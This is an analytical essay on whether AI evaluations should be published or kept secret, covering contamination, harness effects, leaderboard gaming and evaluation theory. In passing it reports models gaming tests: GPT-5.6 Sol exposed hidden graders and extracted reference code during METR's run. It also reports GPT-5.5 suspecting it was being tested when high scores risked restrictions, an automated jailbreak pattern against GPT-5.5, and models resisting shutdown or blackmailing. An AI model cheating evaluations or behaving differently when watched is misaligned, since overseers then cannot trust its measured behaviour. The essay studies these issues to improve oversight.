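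METR withheld its prompts and code but published its findings, its methods, and a long account of the investigation's limitations. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

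That statement is useful because it comes from people who saw what was removed. Readers still have to trust METR, which acknowledges that it was under pressure. It used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions but says this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, and readers cannot tell which ones.

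### Trusting a judgement nobody else can check

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing incidents in which their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what happened. Selective disclosure lets a few outsiders do so, but everyone else has to trust those outsiders.

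The White House goes further by keeping its framework for testing frontier models unpublished. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, objects that the public will not know the criteria, the companies taking part or the "trusted partners" who get early access. People may then suspect favouritism when the government approves a model, or a political grudge when it rejects one. The article accepts that some details could help attackers, but says the government should withhold only those details. Cotra's point about judging the evaluators applies here too.

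Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny compelling and suggest two ways to provide some of it without exposing the tests. An official body could accredit evaluators who meet a quality standard, and California's new register of auditors is a step in that direction. Evaluators could also vary secrecy with the sensitivity of the subject, keeping tests that involve national security private but publishing much more about others.

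If secrecy did vary in this way, evaluators could be quite open about their tests for flattery. The auditor could publish the rubric, the grades it disagreed with and its terms with the company. Only the conversations would need to stay secret, and a digital fingerprint published beforehand could later show that nobody had changed them.

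## The case that published evaluations would tell the public little

Sceptics doubt that a company's tests are worth seeing, which people assume when they argue about whether the public or only an auditor should see them. They think current evaluations are too weak to support conclusions about how a product will behave, so publishing them would tell people little. At worst, a good score would make people trust a product more than the evidence justifies.

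Sceptics mainly question construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the prevailing methods fundamentally inadequate and wants evaluators to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have a much longer history of assessment. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, doubts that tests of a model can predict its economic or scientific impact at all, because that impact also depends on the society that uses it.

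### The set-up changes the score

The 59% improvement in hacking that OpenAI cites comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily as the token budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. The improvement required only more computing and no particular technical skill, so the score partly reflects how much computing the tester chose to use.

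A low token limit can also hide an ability completely. In a set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who allowed fewer than 10 million would have recorded all of these as failures. AISI deliberately caps one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate the measure it uses to compare them. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

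The harness can matter even more than the budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results on a test of unfamiliar games with no instructions. With a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, the model scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting, for about $17,000. Depending on the harness, the test looks either still fairly hard for the model or nearly solved.

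Everyday behaviour may depend less on the computing budget. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing made no difference on HealthBench, where every model plateaued within the standard budget. More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A chatbot cannot similarly check whether it has flattered someone, so its standing instructions and memory probably matter more than its budget.

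A low success rate can also look more reassuring than it should. If a hacking attempt works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

### Shortcuts inflate the score

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

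chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a very capable model, the estimate of h depends heavily on the longest tasks, so a few wrongly marked runs can change it a lot.

The shortcuts that METR discounted for GPT-5.4 had roughly doubled its estimated horizon. The next case was worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

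| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A sceptic could fairly ask what the public would have gained from seeing the time horizon tasks, when METR had to rely on other evidence.

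METR also found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught other incidents, so METR thought the company would probably notice something more serious. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Most readers of a system card would take a falling rate of misbehaviour as good news. METR says a traditional test before release cannot determine whether models have improved or are avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

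### Refusals and single messages

A chatbot can achieve a high refusal rate partly by turning away people in crisis, as Anthropic has warned. The rate also depends on how hard testers try to get around the safeguards. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's own coding tool to automate the attack. Readers would not have learned of this weakness from a high refusal rate on plainly worded requests.

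Testing only one message at a time can also miss failures that become more likely as a conversation continues. In an invented example, a chatbot has a 0.2% chance of encouraging a user's despair in its first reply, and the chance rises by 0.2 percentage points with each further reply, reaching 4% by the twentieth. If the risks are independent, about 35% of 20-reply conversations will include at least one such reply, but a test of 200 opening messages would find no failures about two-thirds of the time. A company could therefore honestly report a perfect score for a product that often fails in long conversations.

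### Averages hide unreliability

Two very different products could have the same average score of 97%. One might have a 97% chance of getting each question right, while the other always gets the same 97% of questions right and the same 3% wrong. If a user asks the same question four times, the first product gets all four answers right about 89% of the time, and the second does so 97% of the time. The second product's faults would also be easier to find and fix.

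*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Google built to measure this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they were evidently able to answer the questions, but not consistently.

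These figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the results less relevant to text-only products. Each question also takes only one turn, so the test does not measure consistency over a long conversation.

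Demonstrating very high reliability takes a lot of testing. METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success because doing so would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For everyday behaviour, a company using the interval from the flattery test would need about 380 conversations without a single failure to show that the true failure rate was below 1%, and about 3,800 to show that it was below 0.1%.

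### Broad scores and narrow cases

A company can report its evaluation suite as a few broad scores or as thousands of narrow ones, and each choice loses something.

A broad score doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose that 20 of the 200 conversations in the flattery test involve users who have just lost their jobs, and that 10 of the 12 failures are among those 20. The overall rate is still 6%, but the chatbot flatters half of the unemployed users and only about 1% of everyone else. Even with only 20 conversations, the interval for the unemployed users is about 30% to 70%, so the problem is clearly real. A product manager who saw only the overall score might tighten the chatbot's general instructions, even though the problem was how it responded to one kind of user.

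Kelly and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while designing their test. In a 500-question pilot, a single question in a broad category such as visual perception often tested several skills. They divided the material into 23 narrower abilities so that a wrong answer would show more clearly what had gone wrong.

Narrow categories have the opposite weakness, because each contains so few cases. The finished version of *Humanity's First Exam* has only eight questions on cause and effect and 12 on general arithmetic. If a company split its 200 flattery conversations into 20 types of 10 each, a type with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of up to 28%. With thousands of types, some would look alarming by chance, and a company could publicise the ones that looked good. The total also depends on how much each type counts. If every type counts equally, flattery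 about a poem affects it as much as flattery about stopping medication.

A sensible compromise is to choose the main groups of cases before running the test, publish the score and number of cases for each group, and keep the individual results available to anyone who needs to investigate. The groups should reflect differences that would change what the company does, such as the user's age, the stakes of the decision, or the length of the conversation.

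None of this shows whether the test cases cover real use. Companies can check by comparing the test with a sample of actual conversations. If a quarter of users ask about money but only 2% of the test items do, the overall score does not describe the product's typical behaviour. But a random sample will usually miss rare situations that could do serious harm. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 200, although it would occur about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. Companies therefore need a random sample to estimate how often failures happen and a separate set of hand-picked cases to look for the worst ones. Averaging the two results would produce a number with no clear meaning.

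Another check is to ask people who have not seen the suite to look for failures. If they found 40 distinct kinds and the suite already tested for 30, it might cover around 75% of such failures, or roughly 60% to 86% allowing for chance. This estimate would be too high if the outsiders thought of much the same things as the company's staff. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* similarly invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

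In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that product and engineering teams should test each workflow in a product, before release and during use, and adapt the tests to what users do and how much risk is acceptable. They compare this to user experience research, which uses different methods at different stages of product development. They have a commercial interest, since Chowdhury's company builds infrastructure for such tests, but the argument is good. Adapting tests in this way also makes publication less useful, because the more closely a test follows one company's product, the harder it is to use the results to compare that product with a rival's.

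### Judging biological tests from partial disclosure

Epoch AI's June 2025 review of biological-risk tests covered eight developers, which had disclosed very different amounts. Epoch found no information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk at all.

Epoch could say the most about tests that had public descriptions and example questions. It thought the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark often resembled a science quiz. Another test asks models to find errors that its designers have inserted into published laboratory protocols, but Epoch pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch considered SecureBio's virology test much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their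 own specialities.

Models had already reached the ceiling on most of the public tests. Epoch thought a low score would be good evidence that a model added little risk, but a high score was hard to interpret because answering questions is so different from making a weapon.

Epoch could say much less about the tests that companies had described only briefly. In one Anthropic trial, people with only internet access scored 25%, and one threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric. Epoch accepted that some secrecy about biological tests was justified but doubted that safety explained omissions like this one.

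It nevertheless found Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. Weak tests can justify a precaution even when they cannot show that a product is safe. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest when a company uses its results to reassure people.

### Publishing the assumptions

One response is for developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, as Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify*. For the flattery test, the claim to defend might be that the chatbot rarely flatters people about important decisions. The company would then have to defend at least five assumptions:

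1. The 200 conversations resemble the ones in which flattery does real harm.
2. The tested version has the same instructions, memory and filters as the one users get.
3. The grader recognises flattery about as well as a well-informed person would.
4. The chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
5. Later updates will not change the result.

The company could support the second with a configuration record and the third with a comparison against human graders, but it might have almost no evidence for the fourth. Admitting this next to the 6% score would make readers less likely to treat the score as a guarantee, without revealing any test items.

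Companies might fill such a list with standard wording that commits them to nothing. To prevent this, Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if evaluations show unacceptable danger or if a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. Since they doubt that developers can justify many of the assumptions yet, a strict version of the rule could stop frontier development. People who think the risks are extreme may welcome that, but it would be a disproportionate response to flattery. An honest list would be valuable even without the penalty.

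### Whether evaluations can do harm

The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that outside evaluation as a whole does more harm than good. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Besides doubting that evaluators are independent, the author makes two main arguments.

One argument is that evaluations help only if the law requires companies to act on bad results. The author says no such law exists and knows of no case where an outside evaluation forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. Evaluation work also takes money and talent away from campaigns for stricter laws.

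The other argument is that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. The author thinks that if experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, companies should have to prove that it will not. Evaluations instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The public may mistake a lack of alarming results for evidence of safety. The author quotes AISI's statement that its aim "is not to designate any system as 'safe'".

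Several commenters on the post disagreed. One listed laws that already regulate AI, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and said evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist. Commenters also compared AI with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers had to prove their drugs safe and effective only after decades of weaker regulation and a public outcry over a specific disaster.

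The post's critics are right that the law has since changed, but its author still has a point about consequences. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and doesn't require any thresholds for flattery. The claim that evaluations distract from campaigning is harder to assess, since nobody knows what the same people would otherwise have done. The author also says that ControlAI uses Anthropic's published results on blackmail by AI models and a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down. ControlAI evidently finds these test results useful for persuading people that the risks are serious.

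Evaluators sometimes warn against reading too much into their work. METR told readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR also said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. A company that quoted METR's favourable conclusion without the warning about oversight could easily give the false assurance that sceptics fear.

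### Faults that people find only by seeing the tests

Supporters of publication can reply that sceptics know about many of these faults only because someone was able to inspect the tests. Secrecy would leave the faults in place and make them harder to notice. This reply works better for some faults than for others.

Publication works well for finding mistakes in test items. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, researchers at FutureHouse examined that benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions and suggested that around 30% of the answers could be wrong. The benchmark is separate from Google's test and much harder. Its team partly replicated the finding and said it hoped to revise the questions continuously. The FutureHouse researchers needed the questions and answers for this check, as did the researchers who found that HealthBench's rubrics missed planted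 medical errors.

Readers can sometimes find gaps in a test's coverage without seeing the full test. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* used published task descriptions to examine why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. There were apparently only six such tasks, most of them hacking contests. The post suggests that the score partly reflected Anthropic's caution about hacking, which would make it a poor guide to the model's general ability. METR's current suite is larger, but the example shows that descriptions of individual tasks can reveal a weakness that the overall curve does not show. The descriptions also revealed which skills a company could train to raise its score. Epoch's criticism of the biological tests similarly required clear descriptions and some example questions, but not every question.

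The reply is weaker when the fault is in a test's set-up. AISI and ARC Prize discovered the effects of budget and harness by changing their own tests, and METR found the cheating by reviewing its own runs. They needed full access to the tests and transcripts, but the public only needed them to report the results under each set-up. METR did that with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, without publishing the tasks. Anyone can spot the weaknesses of refusal rates and single-message tests with even less disclosure, from a sentence or two about the method, provided the company includes it.

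## Whether publishing a test spoils it

Publishing a test makes its faults easier to find, but it can also make later scores misleading. Developers and models can game a test in at least four ways, and publication affects some of these ways more than others.

| How a score becomes misleading | Effect of publishing the items |
|---|---|
| Test items get into a model's training data | Makes this much more likely |
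| A developer trains narrowly for the kind of task in the test | Makes this easier, though a description of the task may be enough |
| A developer tests many versions in private and reports the best score | Little or none |
| A model recognises that it is being tested | Probably makes this more likely, though models also recognise secret tests |

### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on text from much of the internet, so a model may recite the answers to a public test instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four "base" models, which have had only the first stage of training and mainly continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 public tests, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test,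 with the correct answers.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the typo "examble" in one problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and reference answer, ignoring capitals and spacing, so they probably missed some leaks. When they gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those problems anyway.

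The other developers could have downloaded the same tests, but their models had memorised much less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and lost only 1.5 points overall. None of the four models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, which is also public. Publishing a test makes leaks possible, but how much leaks seems to depend heavily on how developers choose and filter their training data.

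Outsiders can rarely check that filtering. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the main models of 30 developers and found that only nine developers had disclosed enough about the overlap between training and test data. Four had released their training data, and five had published statistics and a method. The survey did not judge whether the methods were any good. OpenAI was among the nine, yet its GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

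Disclosure does not seem to have improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap. The two surveys used different criteria and covered different companies, so they do not prove that disclosure got worse.

Keeping a test off the internet does not fully protect it. Zhang and colleagues point out that test designers often use material that is already public, and that developers may store the questions evaluators send to their models. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one. Some contamination depends on the particular test run, so nobody can certify a test as uncontaminated when it is released.

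SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, gives some idea of how long a public test can stay useful. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and reported 18 months later, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), that contamination and flawed tasks had made it a poor measure of the best models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. But the tasks came from public software projects, so those solutions were online before the test existed.

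### Training for a known task

A developer can also raise its score without training on the test items. It can write similar examples to train on, train the model in the answer format or concentrate on the skills the test rewards. If a company knew that the flattery test was mostly about business plans, it could train its chatbot to spot double-counted customers without making it any less flattering about poetry.

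One way to check whether models have learned a published test is to change its tasks slightly. DeepSWE is a coding test with 113 tasks that its designers wrote from scratch. According to Epoch AI, they never added the solutions to the public projects that the tasks are about. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of those tasks. *Benchleaking* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This suggests that the models had partly learned the originals. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, but measuring that effect would require a model that had never encountered the originals.

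The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned some grading rules it should not have had access to. One task asks for a four-part harmony, and its grader checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges. It could have guessed them, since harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges. But guesswork alone does not easily explain why an AI judge found unstated rules of this kind in its answers for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the previous version, Kimi K3.

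Developers can train for a test even when nobody knows its items in advance, as long as they know what kind of items to expect. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users type whatever they like, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising the Arena's share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a closely related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

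### Reporting the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They examined about two million match-ups involving 243 models and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the three months before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none.

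Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of match-ups, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

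The effect of testing more versions is less certain. The paper estimates in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had models competing on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment.

The same thing could happen with the flattery test. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 6%, and the launch threshold is still 5%. The chatbot would have about a 34% chance of passing a single test of 200 conversations by luck. If the company made five versions, all with the same 6% failure rate, and tested each on a fresh set of 200 conversations, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 88%. The company could then release that version and report its score accurately.

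Keeping the conversations secret would not prevent this. Readers need more disclosure about the testing, starting with how many versions the company tried. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once. A company could apply the first rule to its own system cards by reporting the scores of every version it seriously considered releasing. It could also rerun the test on the winning version with new conversations, which would remove most of the luck.

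### Models that recognise a test

In Apollo Research's evaluation, GPT-5.5 seemed to suspect a test in 52% of the samples where high scores could lead to restrictions on it but, OpenAI reports, in none of the comparison samples. Apollo could find this out only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning.

The contrast between 52% and zero suggests that the threat made the model suspicious, rather than any memory of the questions. A secret test with the same threat would probably have done so too. Publication could still make the problem worse. A model that can recite the rest of a test after reading one question, as ERNIE could, could easily recognise the test. If it then behaved better than usual, the company might measure a lower rate of flattery than real users would encounter.

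Secrecy is therefore only a partial remedy for evaluation awareness. Making the test more like ordinary use probably matters more. Evaluators can sample new replies to real conversations, as OpenAI did when it measured flattery in GPT-5. They can also compare the results of a staged test with the product's behaviour after release.

### Why an evaluator might hide its tasks

Two papers by Sang Truong and co-authors use economic theory to explain how secrecy could improve what developers do. One, the position paper that separates a test's content from its design, reviews other researchers' formal models rather than presenting its own. In one of these models, an employer rewards a worker's performance without revealing which measures will count most, so the worker has to put effort into all of them. This can work better than the best open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more about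 their own strengths than the employer does.

Truong and colleagues also compare AI tests with the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its questions stay secret, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues want AI tests to follow this example, but would keep scoring thresholds secret too. Hiding thresholds might be reasonable for a public leaderboard, but it would be a mistake for a product launch, because the company could move the threshold after seeing the score.

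Their other paper does contain a formal model. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, imagine an outside evaluator who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society, but who knows about only some of the relevant tasks. The developer may know about others, and simply wants the highest published score. The value of a model θ to society is:

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

Here f(θ) is the model's score on task f, and μ(f) is the weight given to that task according to how much it matters. The weights add up to 1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and how it will reward scores, the developer chooses its model, and then the evaluator runs the test.

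If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the list leaves out any relevant tasks, no scoring rule based on it can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator instead hides the list and tests one task from it at random, the developer does best by preparing for every task that it thinks might be there. Compared with the best possible model, the loss to society is then at most:

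4B × TV(μ, π)

Here π represents the developer's beliefs about which tasks the evaluator might use, and B is the most that the choice of model could change any task's score. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that μ and π give to any group of tasks. If the developer expects the evaluator to test exactly what matters, the distance and the loss are both zero. The limit is loose, because it already equals B at a distance of 0.25, and the loss can never exceed B.

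The result therefore depends on the developer not knowing what the evaluator leaves untested. If a developer correctly guessed that the evaluator tested only in English, it would still neglect other languages.

Testing a single task also gives a very noisy score, so a real evaluator would use several, and developers would learn about them over time. In the model, if the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and there are N relevant tasks in total, the upper limit on the loss becomes:

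4B × kt ÷ (kt + N)

If there are 1,000 relevant tasks and the evaluator reveals ten in each round, the fraction kt ÷ (kt + N) rises from about 1% after one round to 9% after ten and 50% after 100. The evaluator can counteract this by using complaints and audits to find and fill gaps in its test. The faster it fills them, the more tasks it can reveal. Quadrupling the speed of correction roughly doubles the best number of tasks to reveal in each round.

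Truong and colleagues illustrate these effects in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to a large set of exam questions. The evaluator knew only about tasks that used four of the eight underlying skills. Hiding the tasks helped most when the developer knew about more of the skills and had enough data on them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the test slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is normal for public benchmarks. The exam answers were real, but the simulated developer followed the theory, so the simulation is not evidence of how companies behave.

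A bigger difficulty in applying the theory to the tests in system cards is that it assumes an independent evaluator acting for society, whereas a company usually writes its own tests. Keeping the flattery test secret would hide it from the public and from rivals, but not from the company that has the most to gain from training on it. The theory therefore supports secret tests much more when outsiders control them than when developers do.

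### Rankings hold up better than scores

A test that has lost some of its value may still be good enough for some decisions. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of both of Truong's papers, distinguishes between using a score as a compass, to see whether a model is improving, and using it to certify that a product is ready.

The best evidence for this distinction comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, a widely used test in which models identify what is in a photograph. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, but their ranking hardly changed. The old test was therefore still a good way to choose the best model, even though its accuracy figures were too high to rely on.

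Koyejo warns that models do not always keep their rankings on a new test. Rankings held on the new ImageNet photographs, but those were a harder sample of the same kind of task, and the models had trained for the old test to a similar extent. Contamination can affect one model much more than another, as ERNIE's fall from first to last place shows.

Coding tests have given mixed results. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI reported that the four leading models on SWE-bench Verified also led on its newer test, though with much lower scores. But VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, and that the order of the other models also changed. DeepSWE has different and harder tasks, so contamination may not be the reason for these differences.

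A launch threshold depends on the score itself, so even a stable ranking is little help. Koyejo points out that a team misled by a test during development mostly wastes its own time, but a product that wrongly passes a release test can harm its users.

A company could avoid some of this difficulty by setting a relative threshold, such as requiring a new release to flatter less often than the last one. Leaks could still distort the comparison. The newer model is usually more likely to have been trained on the published conversations, so it could appear to improve when it had only memorised the test.

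### Holding some items back

The most common remedy is to publish some items and keep others secret. Suppose a company writes 1,000 questions to check whether its chatbot gives accurate information about medicines. It picks 300 at random to publish and holds back the other 700. A year later, its new model answers 282 of the public questions correctly (94%) and 602 of the secret ones (86%). The standard error of the difference is:

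√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 300 + 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.019

The gap of 8 percentage points is about 4.2 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This could easily change a launch decision. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, set a sensible rule before testing any model. A model passes if its whole confidence interval is above 90% and fails if the whole interval is below. If the interval crosses 90%, the test needs more items. Under this rule, the public medicine questions would give a clear pass, with an interval of 90.7% to 96.2%, and the secret ones a clear failure, at 83.2% to 88.4%.

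The comparison works only if the two sets were equally difficult to begin with. *AusClinBench* has 30 public items and 112 secret ones, and models scored 3.8 points lower on the public items on average. Leaks would have raised those scores, so the public items were probably harder. Choosing both sets at random from a large collection makes such differences smaller. The company can also test an older model trained before it published any of the questions. If the older model does equally well on both sets, the new model's 8-point gap probably comes from exposure to the public questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a related check, comparing models whose training data end at different dates.

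Publishing test items does not always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, measured the ability of 47 model configurations separately on its public and private items. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public items. But the test was new, so most of the models had probably had little chance to train on it. The comparison would be more informative after a year or two.

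A small gap does not rule out narrow training either, because a model trained on thousands of similar questions about medicines would do well on both sets. Detecting such training requires a different kind of question, such as a worried parent's rambling account of what a child has swallowed.

### Replacing and retiring items

Evaluators can also replace items regularly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system, FLAME, that generates new problems from existing source material. In a check for memorisation, three leading models had to guess the exact wording of one hidden wrong answer to each multiple-choice question. They succeeded much less often than on older public tests but still guessed some correctly, possibly because the generated answers followed a pattern.

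For the flattery test, a company could keep the underlying situations and change the business, the mistake and the user's manner. But it would then be hard to know whether a change in the score came from the chatbot or from the new conversations. Zhang and colleagues note that regular replacement makes long-term trends hard to interpret and costs money. Reusing some secret conversations in consecutive tests would help the company distinguish changes in the chatbot from changes in the test.

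The company can publish conversations it no longer needs. If it replaced 50 of the 200 conversations every three months and released the old ones, each would stay secret for about a year and outsiders could eventually read them all. The company could add a canary string to the released conversations, a unique sequence of characters that marks text for developers to leave out of training data. A model that can produce the string has probably been trained on the file. Zhang and colleagues warn that people can lose or remove the string when they copy a test, and that filtering depends on developers' cooperation.

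Delayed publication would come too late to influence the launch. But it would give the company a reason to be careful, because outsiders would eventually find any bad grading. It would also protect the current test better than immediate publication, as long as the new conversations were not too similar to the old ones.

### Hidden tests that outsiders cannot check

The dispute over FrontierMath in early 2025 showed why people may distrust a secret test. Epoch AI kept these very difficult mathematics problems private so that models could not be trained on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. People then learned that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed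 not to train on the material, and admitted it should have been more open about the arrangement.

No public evidence showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement. But the public could not examine the problems or OpenAI's training data, so they had to decide whether to trust the two organisations. Disclosing the funding and access from the start would have helped readers judge the score without revealing any of the problems.

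Similar conflicts can arise when a company both sells training data and runs secret tests, as Scale AI does. Truong and colleagues, drawing on *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025), warn that the data Scale AI sells to developers may resemble its tests. This would give its customers' models an advantage on those tests even if no test item leaked.

Secrecy can also hide faulty items. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but in July it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined them in detail, and a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 public tasks faulty. Five software developers reviewed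 the same cases separately and counted 249. In one task, the instructions specified a single space, but the grader required two.

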